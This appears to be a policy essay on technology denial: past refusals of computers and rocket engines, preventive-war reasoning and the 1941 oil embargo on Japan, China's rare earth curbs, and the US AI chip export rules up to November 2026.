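Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei studied American and Chinese patents in a 2024 article in *Management Science*. Crosignani and colleagues cite it as evidence that American controls encouraged Chinese innovation that relied less on American technology. But Han, Jiang and Mei also associated the separation of the two countries' technologies with lower productivity in Chinese firms. A company that has to reinvent something it used to buy may file many patents and still be worse off.

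### Conditions that favour a substitute

| Refused technology | What the country built | Did it match? | Commercial result | Earlier work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC 6600, France | Mid-range CII computers | No | Merged with Honeywell-Bull in 1976 | Yes, an existing computer industry |
| Cray X-MP, India | PARAM, 1991 | On some tasks | About 30 sold by 1996 | Yes, from about 1986 |
| Russian engine technology, India | Cryogenic engine, 2014 | Largely, two decades late | Sales mainly with a later engine | Small studies |
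| Intel processors, China | TaihuLight, 2016; upgraded Tianhe-2, 2018 | In arithmetic, less so in memory | State users, few other sales | Yes, from the 2000s |

All three countries had skilled engineers, so we can't tell from these cases how much skill matters. Libya is a better test because it bought a centrifuge plant but left many of the parts in crates. The four cases are also famous partly because the refused country built something, so they probably make that outcome look more common than it is.

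Access to other suppliers made the biggest difference to how quickly a country built its own version. India finished PARAM in three years because it could buy processors from Britain, and when those became too slow, C-DAC switched to Intel's. The engine took two decades because no other country would teach India to make one at a price India would pay. But other suppliers can also remove the need for a substitute. France had little reason to build a giant computer when its civilian scientists could buy American ones and its weapons designers already had an IBM Stretch.

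A large home market seems to matter more for keeping an industry alive than for starting one. India built PARAM with hardly any market, on a budget little more than the price of one Cray. France had far more computer buyers, but many preferred IBM, and CII depended on the government. China's market was much larger than either, but most buyers were free to choose Intel. The 2015 refusal covered a few supercomputing centres, so it gave Chinese chip designers few new customers. The listings that Crosignani and colleagues studied affected a wider range of companies, so they sent more business to Chinese suppliers.

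It also helps if engineers can learn the technology from books and articles. Scientists had published a great deal about parallel computing by 1988, and C-DAC's recruits could learn the rest by writing software and running it. A failed program wastes a few hours, whereas India's failed engine flight in 2010 destroyed a rocket and a satellite and was followed by more than three years of further work. That is why India gained more from Russian teaching than from the engines alone. The French bomb fits this condition less neatly, because its designers lacked a single idea that could be written down in a short paper but that other nuclear powers kept secret.

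Latecomers have more time to catch up when a technology changes slowly. Rockets still use hydrogen engines that first flew in the 1960s, so India's was useful even after a twenty-year wait. A supercomputer that took twenty years to copy would be obsolete, and Soviet engineers had the same problem when they copied IBM's machines. But rapid change helped C-DAC, because it could buy each new generation of processors instead of making it. Rapid progress therefore hurts a country most when the component that is improving is the one it is refused, as with Intel's processors in 2015, and when no other supplier will sell it.

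## Can denial provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent?

A country that cannot quickly replace what it has lost may give in, retaliate or go to war. It may choose war because it expects to grow weaker without its supplies and would rather fight before that happens. The state imposing the denial may also want to strike first if its rival is making progress anyway. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites for this reason in the 1960s, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's in 2025.

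### When waiting becomes worse than fighting

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it fears being weaker later. James Fearon gave the standard explanation in 1995. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so they should prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. But a state that is growing stronger cannot convincingly promise to keep to the settlement once it could get more. The weakening state may therefore fight now, even if today's terms are fair.

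Copeland's theory of trade expectations explains how a supplier can create this fear. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) discusses an example from his book *Economic Interdependence and War*. A state's economy would produce 100 units without trade and 110 with it. If its partner stops trading, output drops to 85, because the economy has specialised and no longer makes everything it needs. As soon as the state expects a cutoff, it may consider war to avoid that drop, even though its current trade has not changed.

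A hypothetical example shows when fighting becomes the better choice. Two states dispute territory worth 100 points. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 15 points from the fighting, whoever wins. If they divide the territory peacefully according to their chances of winning, each gets 50 points, compared with an expected 35 from war. One state then cuts off the other's fuel. The target can fight while it still has fuel in stock, or wait and settle after it runs out.

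| What the target expects | Value of waiting | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies continue | 50 | 35 |
| A cutoff, but other suppliers help, so its chance of winning falls to 40% | 40 | 35 |
| A cutoff that lowers its chance of winning to 30% | 30 | 35 |
| Supplies return for a concession worth 10 | 40 | 35 |
| The same offer, with an even chance that the supplier breaks its word | 30 | 35 |

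The target does better by fighting if it expects to lose more than 15 points by waiting. In the last row, it would end up with 40 points if the supplier kept its word and 20 if the supplier broke it, because the target would have made the concession and still be short of fuel. The target would accept only if it thought the supplier was at least 75 percent likely to keep its word.

A state that fears its rival's new weapon faces the same calculation. If the weapon would lower the state's chance of winning from 50 to 30 percent, the state has a reason to attack first. Export controls that limit the drop to 10 percentage points remove that reason. This fits McCormack and Pascoe's argument that sanctions can prevent wars.

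It is hard to test how often real governments reason this way. Copeland examined periods of great-power crisis and war from 1790 to 1991 and claims support for his theory in about 87 percent of cases. But Benjamin Fordham, a reviewer, objects that Copeland studied only periods that ended in a crisis or war. That leaves out cutoffs that the target put up with, as France and India did when the United States refused them computers. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, add that Copeland does not trace expectations of trade to objective features of the international system. This makes it hard to predict which states will fear a cutoff.

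### The embargo on Japan

When Japan invaded China in 1937, its forces depended heavily on American supplies. Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, and at least three quarters of those imports came from the United States. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) describes how the Americans gradually reduced other exports. In July 1940 Congress let President Roosevelt restrict goods needed for national defence. That month he required licences for machine tool exports and stopped sales to Japan of high-octane aviation fuel and certain grades of scrap iron and steel. He banned exports of all scrap iron in September, iron ore and steel in December, and copper and several other metals in January 1941, but still allowed sales of ordinary oil.

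In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Japan could still buy oil if the State Department granted an export licence and the Treasury released the dollars to pay for it. Roosevelt intended the freeze as a noose that he could "give … a jerk now and then". He thought a complete embargo might drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies.

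Officials who wanted harsher sanctions, including Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, refused every Japanese application. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets, and Japan lost between half and three quarters of its foreign trade. According to Record, Roosevelt discovered in August that all oil sales had stopped, and he left the embargo in place.

Other scholars think the embargo was deliberate. Lehmann (2009) sees it as the product of a long-standing American strategy, and Vasquez and Owsiak (2025) argue that Roosevelt knew about it and wanted war. His preoccupation with Germany makes it less likely that he wanted to fight Japan so soon. But he had predicted what a complete embargo might lead to, so he at least accepted the risk. His intentions made little difference to Japan's leaders, who could see only that the oil had stopped.

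Japan had enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, and less if it fought a major new campaign. On 6 September Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the national planning board, told a conference before the emperor that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. Two months later the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, warned that the armed forces would have no petroleum in two years. The estimates are more than a year apart, and both men were arguing for action, but under either estimate Japan had a deadline.

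The Japanese navy also wanted to hurry because its strength relative to the American fleet was about to fall. In late 1941 it had 70 percent of the American fleet's tonnage, but it expected to have only 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. This decline was due to American shipbuilding rather than the embargo. Congress had voted in July 1940 to enlarge the fleet by 70 percent, and Japanese shipyards could not keep up. Japan's leaders knew they would probably lose a long war. They hoped to seize Southeast Asia, fortify the Pacific islands and hold out until the Americans tired of fighting.

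The United States would lift the embargo only if Japan left its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdrew from both Indochina and China. In November American officials drafted a smaller, temporary bargain, under which Japan would leave southern Indochina and receive some oil for three months. Vasquez and Owsiak consider this draft the only serious American attempt to avoid war. Secretary of State Cordell Hull dropped it after China's government objected, and on 26 November he gave the Japanese the broader demands. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

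### Would more oil have kept the peace?

Japan was expanding before the embargo. It seized Manchuria in 1931, invaded the rest of China in 1937 and allied itself with Hitler in September 1940. Its leaders approved the move into southern Indochina on 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before Roosevelt froze Japan's assets. American oil had helped Japan fight in China and had not made it more moderate. Record thinks harsh sanctions can amount to an act of war, but he still calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the Pacific War.

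Japan was clearly responsible for the war, and there was a strong moral case for ending the oil sales. The embargo was meant to deter a Japanese advance, but it gave Japan a reason to attack before its oil ran out. Even a short delay might have mattered, because Japanese planners were counting on German success, and the Soviet army began to drive the Germans back from Moscow two days before Pearl Harbor.

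Patrick Shea, another reviewer of Copeland's book, argues that if expectations matter so much, Japan should have attacked before the oil stopped. Japan's oil stocks largely answer this objection, because its forces could still fight in December 1941 but expected to be unable to fight later. Fordham's point about Japanese domestic politics is harder to dismiss. Assassinations and other pressures had helped produce leaders who would not compromise, and a different group might have accepted a loss of status rather than start a war it expected to lose.

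### Why technology is different from fuel

Ships and aircraft burn fuel every day, so an oil embargo can stop them within a couple of years. A state that cannot buy new machine tools or computers can still use the ones it has. It falls behind gradually and has time to look for substitutes, so it has less reason to start a war by a particular date.

Oil is easier to capture than technical skill. Japan expected the wells of the Dutch East Indies to replace American supplies, but a country that captured an advanced factory might lack the engineers, spare parts and software to run it. This matters to arguments about Taiwan and AI chips. The contrast with oil is weaker for machines that need constant servicing from abroad. A government might also feel the same urgency as Japan's leaders if it thought a new technology would leave it permanently weaker.

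The Soviet Union endured CoCom's embargo for about four decades without going to war over it, partly because nuclear weapons would have made war so destructive. If war took 40 points from each side in the invented example instead of 15, fighting now would be worth only 10 points to the target, and waiting would be better in every row of the table. But the target could still retaliate by withholding something its rival needed.

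### China's rare earth controls

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, among other things. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent of it. China restricted other minerals first. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these minerals in chips and weapons. According to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), many people saw the ban as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology.

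In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. That September, the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. China responded in October with controls on five more rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the October controls also covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign goods containing American parts.

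Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and each government then suspended its newest rules for a year. American manufacturers could not easily replace the Chinese materials, but both governments could end the dispute with little sacrifice by postponing rules they had just announced. China kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April, so it gave up only part of its leverage.

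The truce did not stop smaller acts of retaliation. In June 2026, two weeks after the United States expanded its list of Chinese military companies, China restricted exports to ten American firms. They included the rare earth producer MP Materials, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*.

On 9 November 2026, a day before its suspension of new rare earth controls was due to end, China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. China and the United States were still negotiating a longer trade deal. A week later, the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* describes a tacit bargain in which the United States would hold off on new technology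 restrictions while China kept exporting minerals. China's foreign ministry said the new rule broke the two sides' understanding and promised "necessary measures", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*.

China nevertheless chose not to bring back its mineral bans. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. Six days later it said some humanoid robots would need export licences. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* links this rule to American restrictions on robots in July, so it may have had little to do with chips.

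The threat of retaliation seems to have restrained both governments so far, but each is trying to become less vulnerable to it. From 1 January the Pentagon will tighten its limits on Chinese magnets, tungsten and tantalum in weapons. It is also investing about $174 million in an Australian gallium plant, according to UA.News' *Pentagon to restrict Chinese minerals for weapons*. Trump said in November that the United States would have all the rare earths it needed within ten months. That looks optimistic, since an industry association says approving new sources of processed materials can take up to two years.

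### Is restraint ever repaid?

The main argument against continuing to supply a rival is that the rival may use its new strength against the supplier. Richard Maass, a third reviewer of Copeland's book, asks why a state would let a rival gain more from trade in return for leverage that the rival can better resist as it grows stronger. Copeland replies that trade can help states build trust, but Maass finds this unconvincing, and Japan's use of American oil supports him.

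Both sides also have complaints about the current truce. American officials say Chinese magnets have arrived too slowly. China's commerce ministry says the US communications regulator has taken more than 20 measures against China since the truce began, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. Iran had a stronger complaint in 2018, when the United States restored sanctions even though Iran was keeping to the limits of its nuclear agreement.

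But China has kept its October 2025 controls suspended for more than a year despite these disputes, so restraint has brought the United States some benefit. The arrangement is easier to sustain because either side can quickly take back what it has given. A supplier cannot take back oil already in a rival's tanks or lessons it has taught a rival's engineers, so it has more reason to be cautious about providing them.

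### What makes a cutoff dangerous

The danger depends first on how badly the target needs the goods. France had little reason to fight over a computer, but Japan's navy could not operate without oil. A sudden cutoff is usually more dangerous than a gradual one because the target has less time to adapt. Shea points out that the economy in Copeland's example could eventually adapt to the loss of trade and recover from 85 units to 100.

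A gradual cutoff can also help a target prepare for war. Japan built up its oil reserves in the late 1930s because it foresaw an embargo, and those reserves made it possible to attack in 1941. Without them, Japan would have been just as desperate but much less able to fight.

Even a sudden loss of vital goods can be less dangerous if the target can accept the terms for ending it. The United States could get China's October controls suspended by postponing a rule of its own. To regain American oil, Japan would have had to give up most of what it had conquered since 1937 and trust that sales would resume. The two cases are too different to prove that better terms would have prevented the Pacific War. But a supplier whose terms the target will almost certainly reject should prepare for retaliation before it stops the supplies.

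## What have the controls on AI chips done so far?

The rule that China's foreign ministry denounced in November 2026 was the latest in a series of controls that began four years earlier. The controls have left Chinese AI companies short of computing power, but China's leading laboratories have continued to train their flagship models on chips from the American company Nvidia, some rented abroad and some reportedly smuggled.

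### Why the United States chose chips

A developer trains an AI model by passing huge amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it. This takes thousands of specialised chips working together, often for months. The developer needs more chips to test ideas and to answer users' questions once the model is finished. Compute, the processing capacity these chips supply, is easier to restrict than research methods, which scientists often publish, or code, which anyone can copy.

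The supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and the American company Micron. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML has never delivered one to China, because the Dutch government withheld permission under American pressure. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, therefore prints fine circuits in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

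### The rules of 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule also covered goods for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories, and extended American control over foreign products made with American technology, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*.

The rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and began to consider a chip's computing power relative to its area, so that manufacturers couldn't avoid the rule by dividing a banned chip into several smaller ones. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* adds that BIS extended the licence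 requirement to 43 countries because Chinese buyers had been getting chips through third countries.

Chinese-owned companies now needed a licence wherever they operated. After the Trump administration dropped a later rule, some doubted that this requirement still applied, so BIS confirmed it on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

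In December 2024 BIS restricted certain high-bandwidth memory and added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List. For 16 organisations on the list, it also claimed control over foreign chipmaking equipment made with American technology, even if the equipment had no American parts (Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*).

Officials had to keep redefining what they controlled, as they had with supercomputers in the 1990s, but this time they mostly closed gaps instead of raising limits.

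### The reversals on the H20 and H200

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia made another chip for China, the H20. It was slow at calculating but had fast memory, which suited it to running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for the chip, which stopped sales. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and had asked Nvidia whether it contained hidden ways to track or disable it, which Nvidia denied.

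In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider licences for such chips case by case, with limits on computing power and memory speed. The government collects its share as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

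By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it held some export licences. Reuters reported that month that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 of the chips to enter from Hong Kong. China's shortage of Nvidia chips therefore results from its own government's choice as well as from American controls.

### How Chinese companies came to rent chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. In January 2025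 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for Chinese companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for close allies and small orders. It also added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Nvidia called the plan "unprecedented and misguided", as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce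 the rule, but took another eighteen months to replace it.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume of computing power" to companies with their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies when these companies rent through a middleman. BIS will review applications case by case.

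A "significant" volume is more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The limit equals about 750 H100s, the same figure as in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is low for training a leading model. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have about the same TPP as H100s.

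If a data centre in Japan rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company, their combined TPP is 11.2 million, so this part of the rule does not apply. If the customer rents another 100, the total reaches 12.8 million and the data centre needs a licence. The customer cannot avoid this by renting 400 chips from each of two linked data centres that share the work.

The rule still applies after delivery. A data centre that begins with only Japanese customers needs a licence if it later rents more than the permitted amount to Chinese ones. Data centres that were already over the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, or they may lose access to American chips. Exporters must also keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

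BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses videos for social media users, because it considers them less of a threat. This exemption will be hard to police, since the same chips can often train a language model.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent do not need these licences if the exporter reports the sales. An American cloud company can therefore keep supplying its data centre in Malaysia, but the limit on serving Chinese customers still applies.

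Another part of the rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have manufacturers such as TSMC make their advanced chips. In 2024 researchers found a TSMC-made processor in one of Huawei's AI products. TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo, which denied any dealings with Huawei. The restrictions also affect some friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli designers without prior approval face immediate disruption.

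Finally, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited exporting chips to data centres abroad in order to serve Chinese companies. This seems inconsistent with its earlier advice that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*), but it had not become law by November. If BIS's claim holds, companies that followed its advice could face penalties for business they thought was legal.

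### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody has a reliable count of the American chips Chinese companies use. Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated that about two million advanced AI chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through arrangements that hid their destination, according to Barik in the Indian Express.

Sigrid Wang of the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30 percent of Chinese firms' AI computing power (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*). Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this overseas capacity to grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

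Together, these two estimates imply that Chinese firms have the equivalent of a little over three million H100s. If Epoch AI is right, and most of the smuggled chips were about as powerful as an H100, smuggling has given China more computing power than renting has. But people in the Chinese industry told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by the Hindustan Times, that the large clusters built with smuggled hardware fell far short of the country's training needs. Both accounts could be true if many of the smuggled chips are weaker models or are spread among small owners.

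The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. People familiar with its business told the Wall Street Journal that it had arranged for billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips to go to China. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls and other laws. The United States began investigating the company in 2024, and since February 2025 Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations about the company's server purchases.

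In November 2026 a research group called Unemployment Labs reported finding numerical traces in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. It considered the traces consistent with training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow companies to sell to China. The finding does not show that anyone smuggled chips, because the companies could have rented Blackwells abroad.

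### The first effects of the November rule

Two days after BIS released the rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it could slow development of a future version of the company's Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company might scale back its long-term target for building data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. At least two companies that build servers with Nvidia chips suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia.

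These statements and decisions came within days of the rule, so they are better evidence of what companies expect than of lasting damage. Chinese companies are already looking for capacity in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious Chinese ties. BIS may also grant some licences.

Chinese companies were short of computing power before the rule. Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers in July, soon after releasing its Kimi K3 model, and apologised in October for limiting how much customers could use an update. In mid-November DeepSeek restricted its chatbot, reportedly to free chips for training. A popular product can cause such shortages even where chips are freely available, but engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that a lack of computing power had repeatedly slowed their research during the past year.

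Companies that build products on existing models have suffered much less. Jia Zijian, who runs an education technology company, told AFP that few such firms train their own models, and that the ones that do rarely need the most powerful chips (The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*).

### How far behind are Chinese models?

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four to eight months behind closed ones. Many of the best open models are Chinese, though the institute was not comparing countries. Both estimates came out before the November rule and most of the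 models of 2026.

Many Chinese AI companies trained their models on American chips. DeepSeek bought its H800s before BIS banned them in 2023, and others rented newer chips abroad. Critics reasonably ask what the controls have achieved if such companies can match American models within a year. The companies' success shows that the early rules had large gaps, so it isn't evidence of what would happen if BIS closed them.

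A company can also follow a leader while using less computing power than the leader did. It can read published research, avoid ideas that failed, and use distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. American companies have been trying to stop Chinese rivals from distilling their models. These methods can keep a follower close without helping it take the lead.

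Comparing the best models also doesn't measure how many people a company can serve or how many experiments it can run. DeepSeek could release an excellent model and still have to ration its chatbot. As with the Soviet lag in computers, nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. A short gap is good evidence that the controls have not kept advanced AI out of China, but it cannot show how much they have slowed Chinese progress.

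### What China can make for itself

Huawei makes China's most powerful domestic AI chips and plans to produce about 750,000 of its latest model in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want. It has put many of its chips in a huge data centre in Inner Mongolia, which according to Epoch AI has only about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the United States. SMIC's factories are running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek are waiting more than a year for the newest chips.

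In September Huawei announced two new AI chips for 2027 and more for 2028 and 2029. Their specifications suggest they will still trail Nvidia's best. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting hundreds of thousands of chips into clusters, which it says approach the performance of the best American hardware.

People familiar with DeepSeek's work told the Wall Street Journal that the company has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips. Until recently, Chinese companies used domestic chips mainly to run finished models. If DeepSeek succeeds, it will show that Chinese hardware can train a leading model, but not that Huawei can make enough chips to meet demand. Wu has also said that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed itself.

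Lithography is a harder problem. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government reportedly wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Even 2030 would be quick, since ASML needed almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. The Chinese engineers know that the method works and have former ASML staff to help them, but their prototype is still a long way from a machine that can run in a factory every day.

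### The bomb as a model

Chinese leaders often compare this effort to "two bombs, one satellite", their name for the programmes that produced the country's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. In April 2018 the United States banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone equipment. On a visit to Hubei province later that month, Xi Jinping recalled that China had succeeded in those programmes by tightening its belt and concentrating its resources, and he told his audience to give up illusions and rely on themselves for important technology.

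In September 2022 a commission led by Xi approved plans for a "new whole-nation system", in which the state would direct companies, universities and laboratories towards technologies that China could not reliably buy. The first AI chip rule came a month later, and China had already set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014. The controls therefore did not create the policy, but they probably gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to follow it, because many had preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them.

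The comparison leaves out how much the Soviet Union contributed to China's bomb before 1960. It also understates how different making chips is from building a bomb. China's weapons scientists had one customer, who cared little about cost, and a few working bombs were enough to change the country's position. Huawei and SMIC have to make millions of chips with very few faults, and then replace them with better ones every year or two.

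## What do the older cases imply for AI chip controls?

Chinese leaders look back to their atomic bomb, but Americans who write about the chip controls usually compare them to CoCom. These writers disagree about how well CoCom worked. Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, expect the chip controls to fail in the same ways CoCom did, but faster. Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes" but later call its results mixed, which is closer to the evidence.

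### Growing lists, leaks and reluctant allies

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, promised a "high fence" around a "small yard", meaning strict controls on very few technologies. Lind and Mastanduno argue that such yards always grow, for the same reasons CoCom's list grew. A former Biden official told them he had fought every day to keep the yard small.

The AI controls have grown. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5, a new model from the American company Anthropic, and the model went offline within days of its launch, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. But controls don't always grow. CoCom's list shrank by almost half between 1952 and 1976, and the United States repeatedly loosened its limits on computer exports in the 1990s. The Trump administration has allowed some sales of the H200 and dropped Biden's worldwide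 licensing rule. Governments seem to expand controls when officials are alarmed and loosen them when exporters push back.

Leaks matter less when the target needs the goods in large quantities. With a few smuggled machines, one shipyard could make quieter propellers for many submarines, whereas training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay. He put the cost of 50,000 Nvidia chips at about $1 billion, and thought smugglers could hide that much trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. At that price, the two million chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 would have cost $40 billion. The estimate is uncertain, and many of the chips may have been cheaper models. But even if their true value was half that, it would still be twice the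 amount Amodei thought would be hard to hide.

Galeev and Sastry's most useful advice is to track exported AI chips through a registry, an idea they take from the researchers Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird. CoCom governments often lost track of goods once they left the factory, and the US government does not know where its exported AI chips are either. A registry would help against resale through third countries. It might also deter legitimate buyers, since Chinese regulators were already asking in 2025 whether Nvidia's H20 contained hidden tracking features.

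Galeev and Sastry, like Lind and Mastanduno, think it will be harder to keep allies committed to the controls this time. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Galeev and Sastry still want stronger joint institutions. Lind and Mastanduno advise against a new CoCom, because a country such as South Korea might refuse to join and Washington would then have to punish an ally. Their caution seems right, partly because the United States needs fewer partners than it did during the Cold War. Dozens of firms made machine tools in the 1980s, but only ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has kept all of these machines out of China without a formal committee.

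Lind and Mastanduno are also right that China absorbs technology far better than the Soviet Union did. China supplies about 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports and lithium-ion batteries. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC, which surprised American officials. But solar cells are much easier to make than EUV machines, and SMIC still gets fewer usable chips from its production lines than TSMC does.

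They also suggest that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) makes the same argument. Chinese engineers have found impressive ways to save computing power, but those methods would achieve even more with plenty of chips. But DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

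### The case that controls make catastrophe less likely

Catastrophe here means deaths or destruction on an enormous scale from war, misuse of AI, or AI systems that escape human control. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get that many, he wrote, both it and the United States would have such systems, and China might put more of its effort into military uses. If it could not, the United States and its allies would be ahead, at least for a time. AI that helps build better AI might then make the lead permanent.

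Other defenders of the controls also start from computing power. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that computing power was likely to be the decisive factor, and that China's best chips were falling further behind, partly because of the controls. Fist, Khan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead to gain time for managing risks and more influence in negotiations. They are less certain than Amodei. They would prepare for a slowdown in AI research but do not know whether it would do more good than harm.

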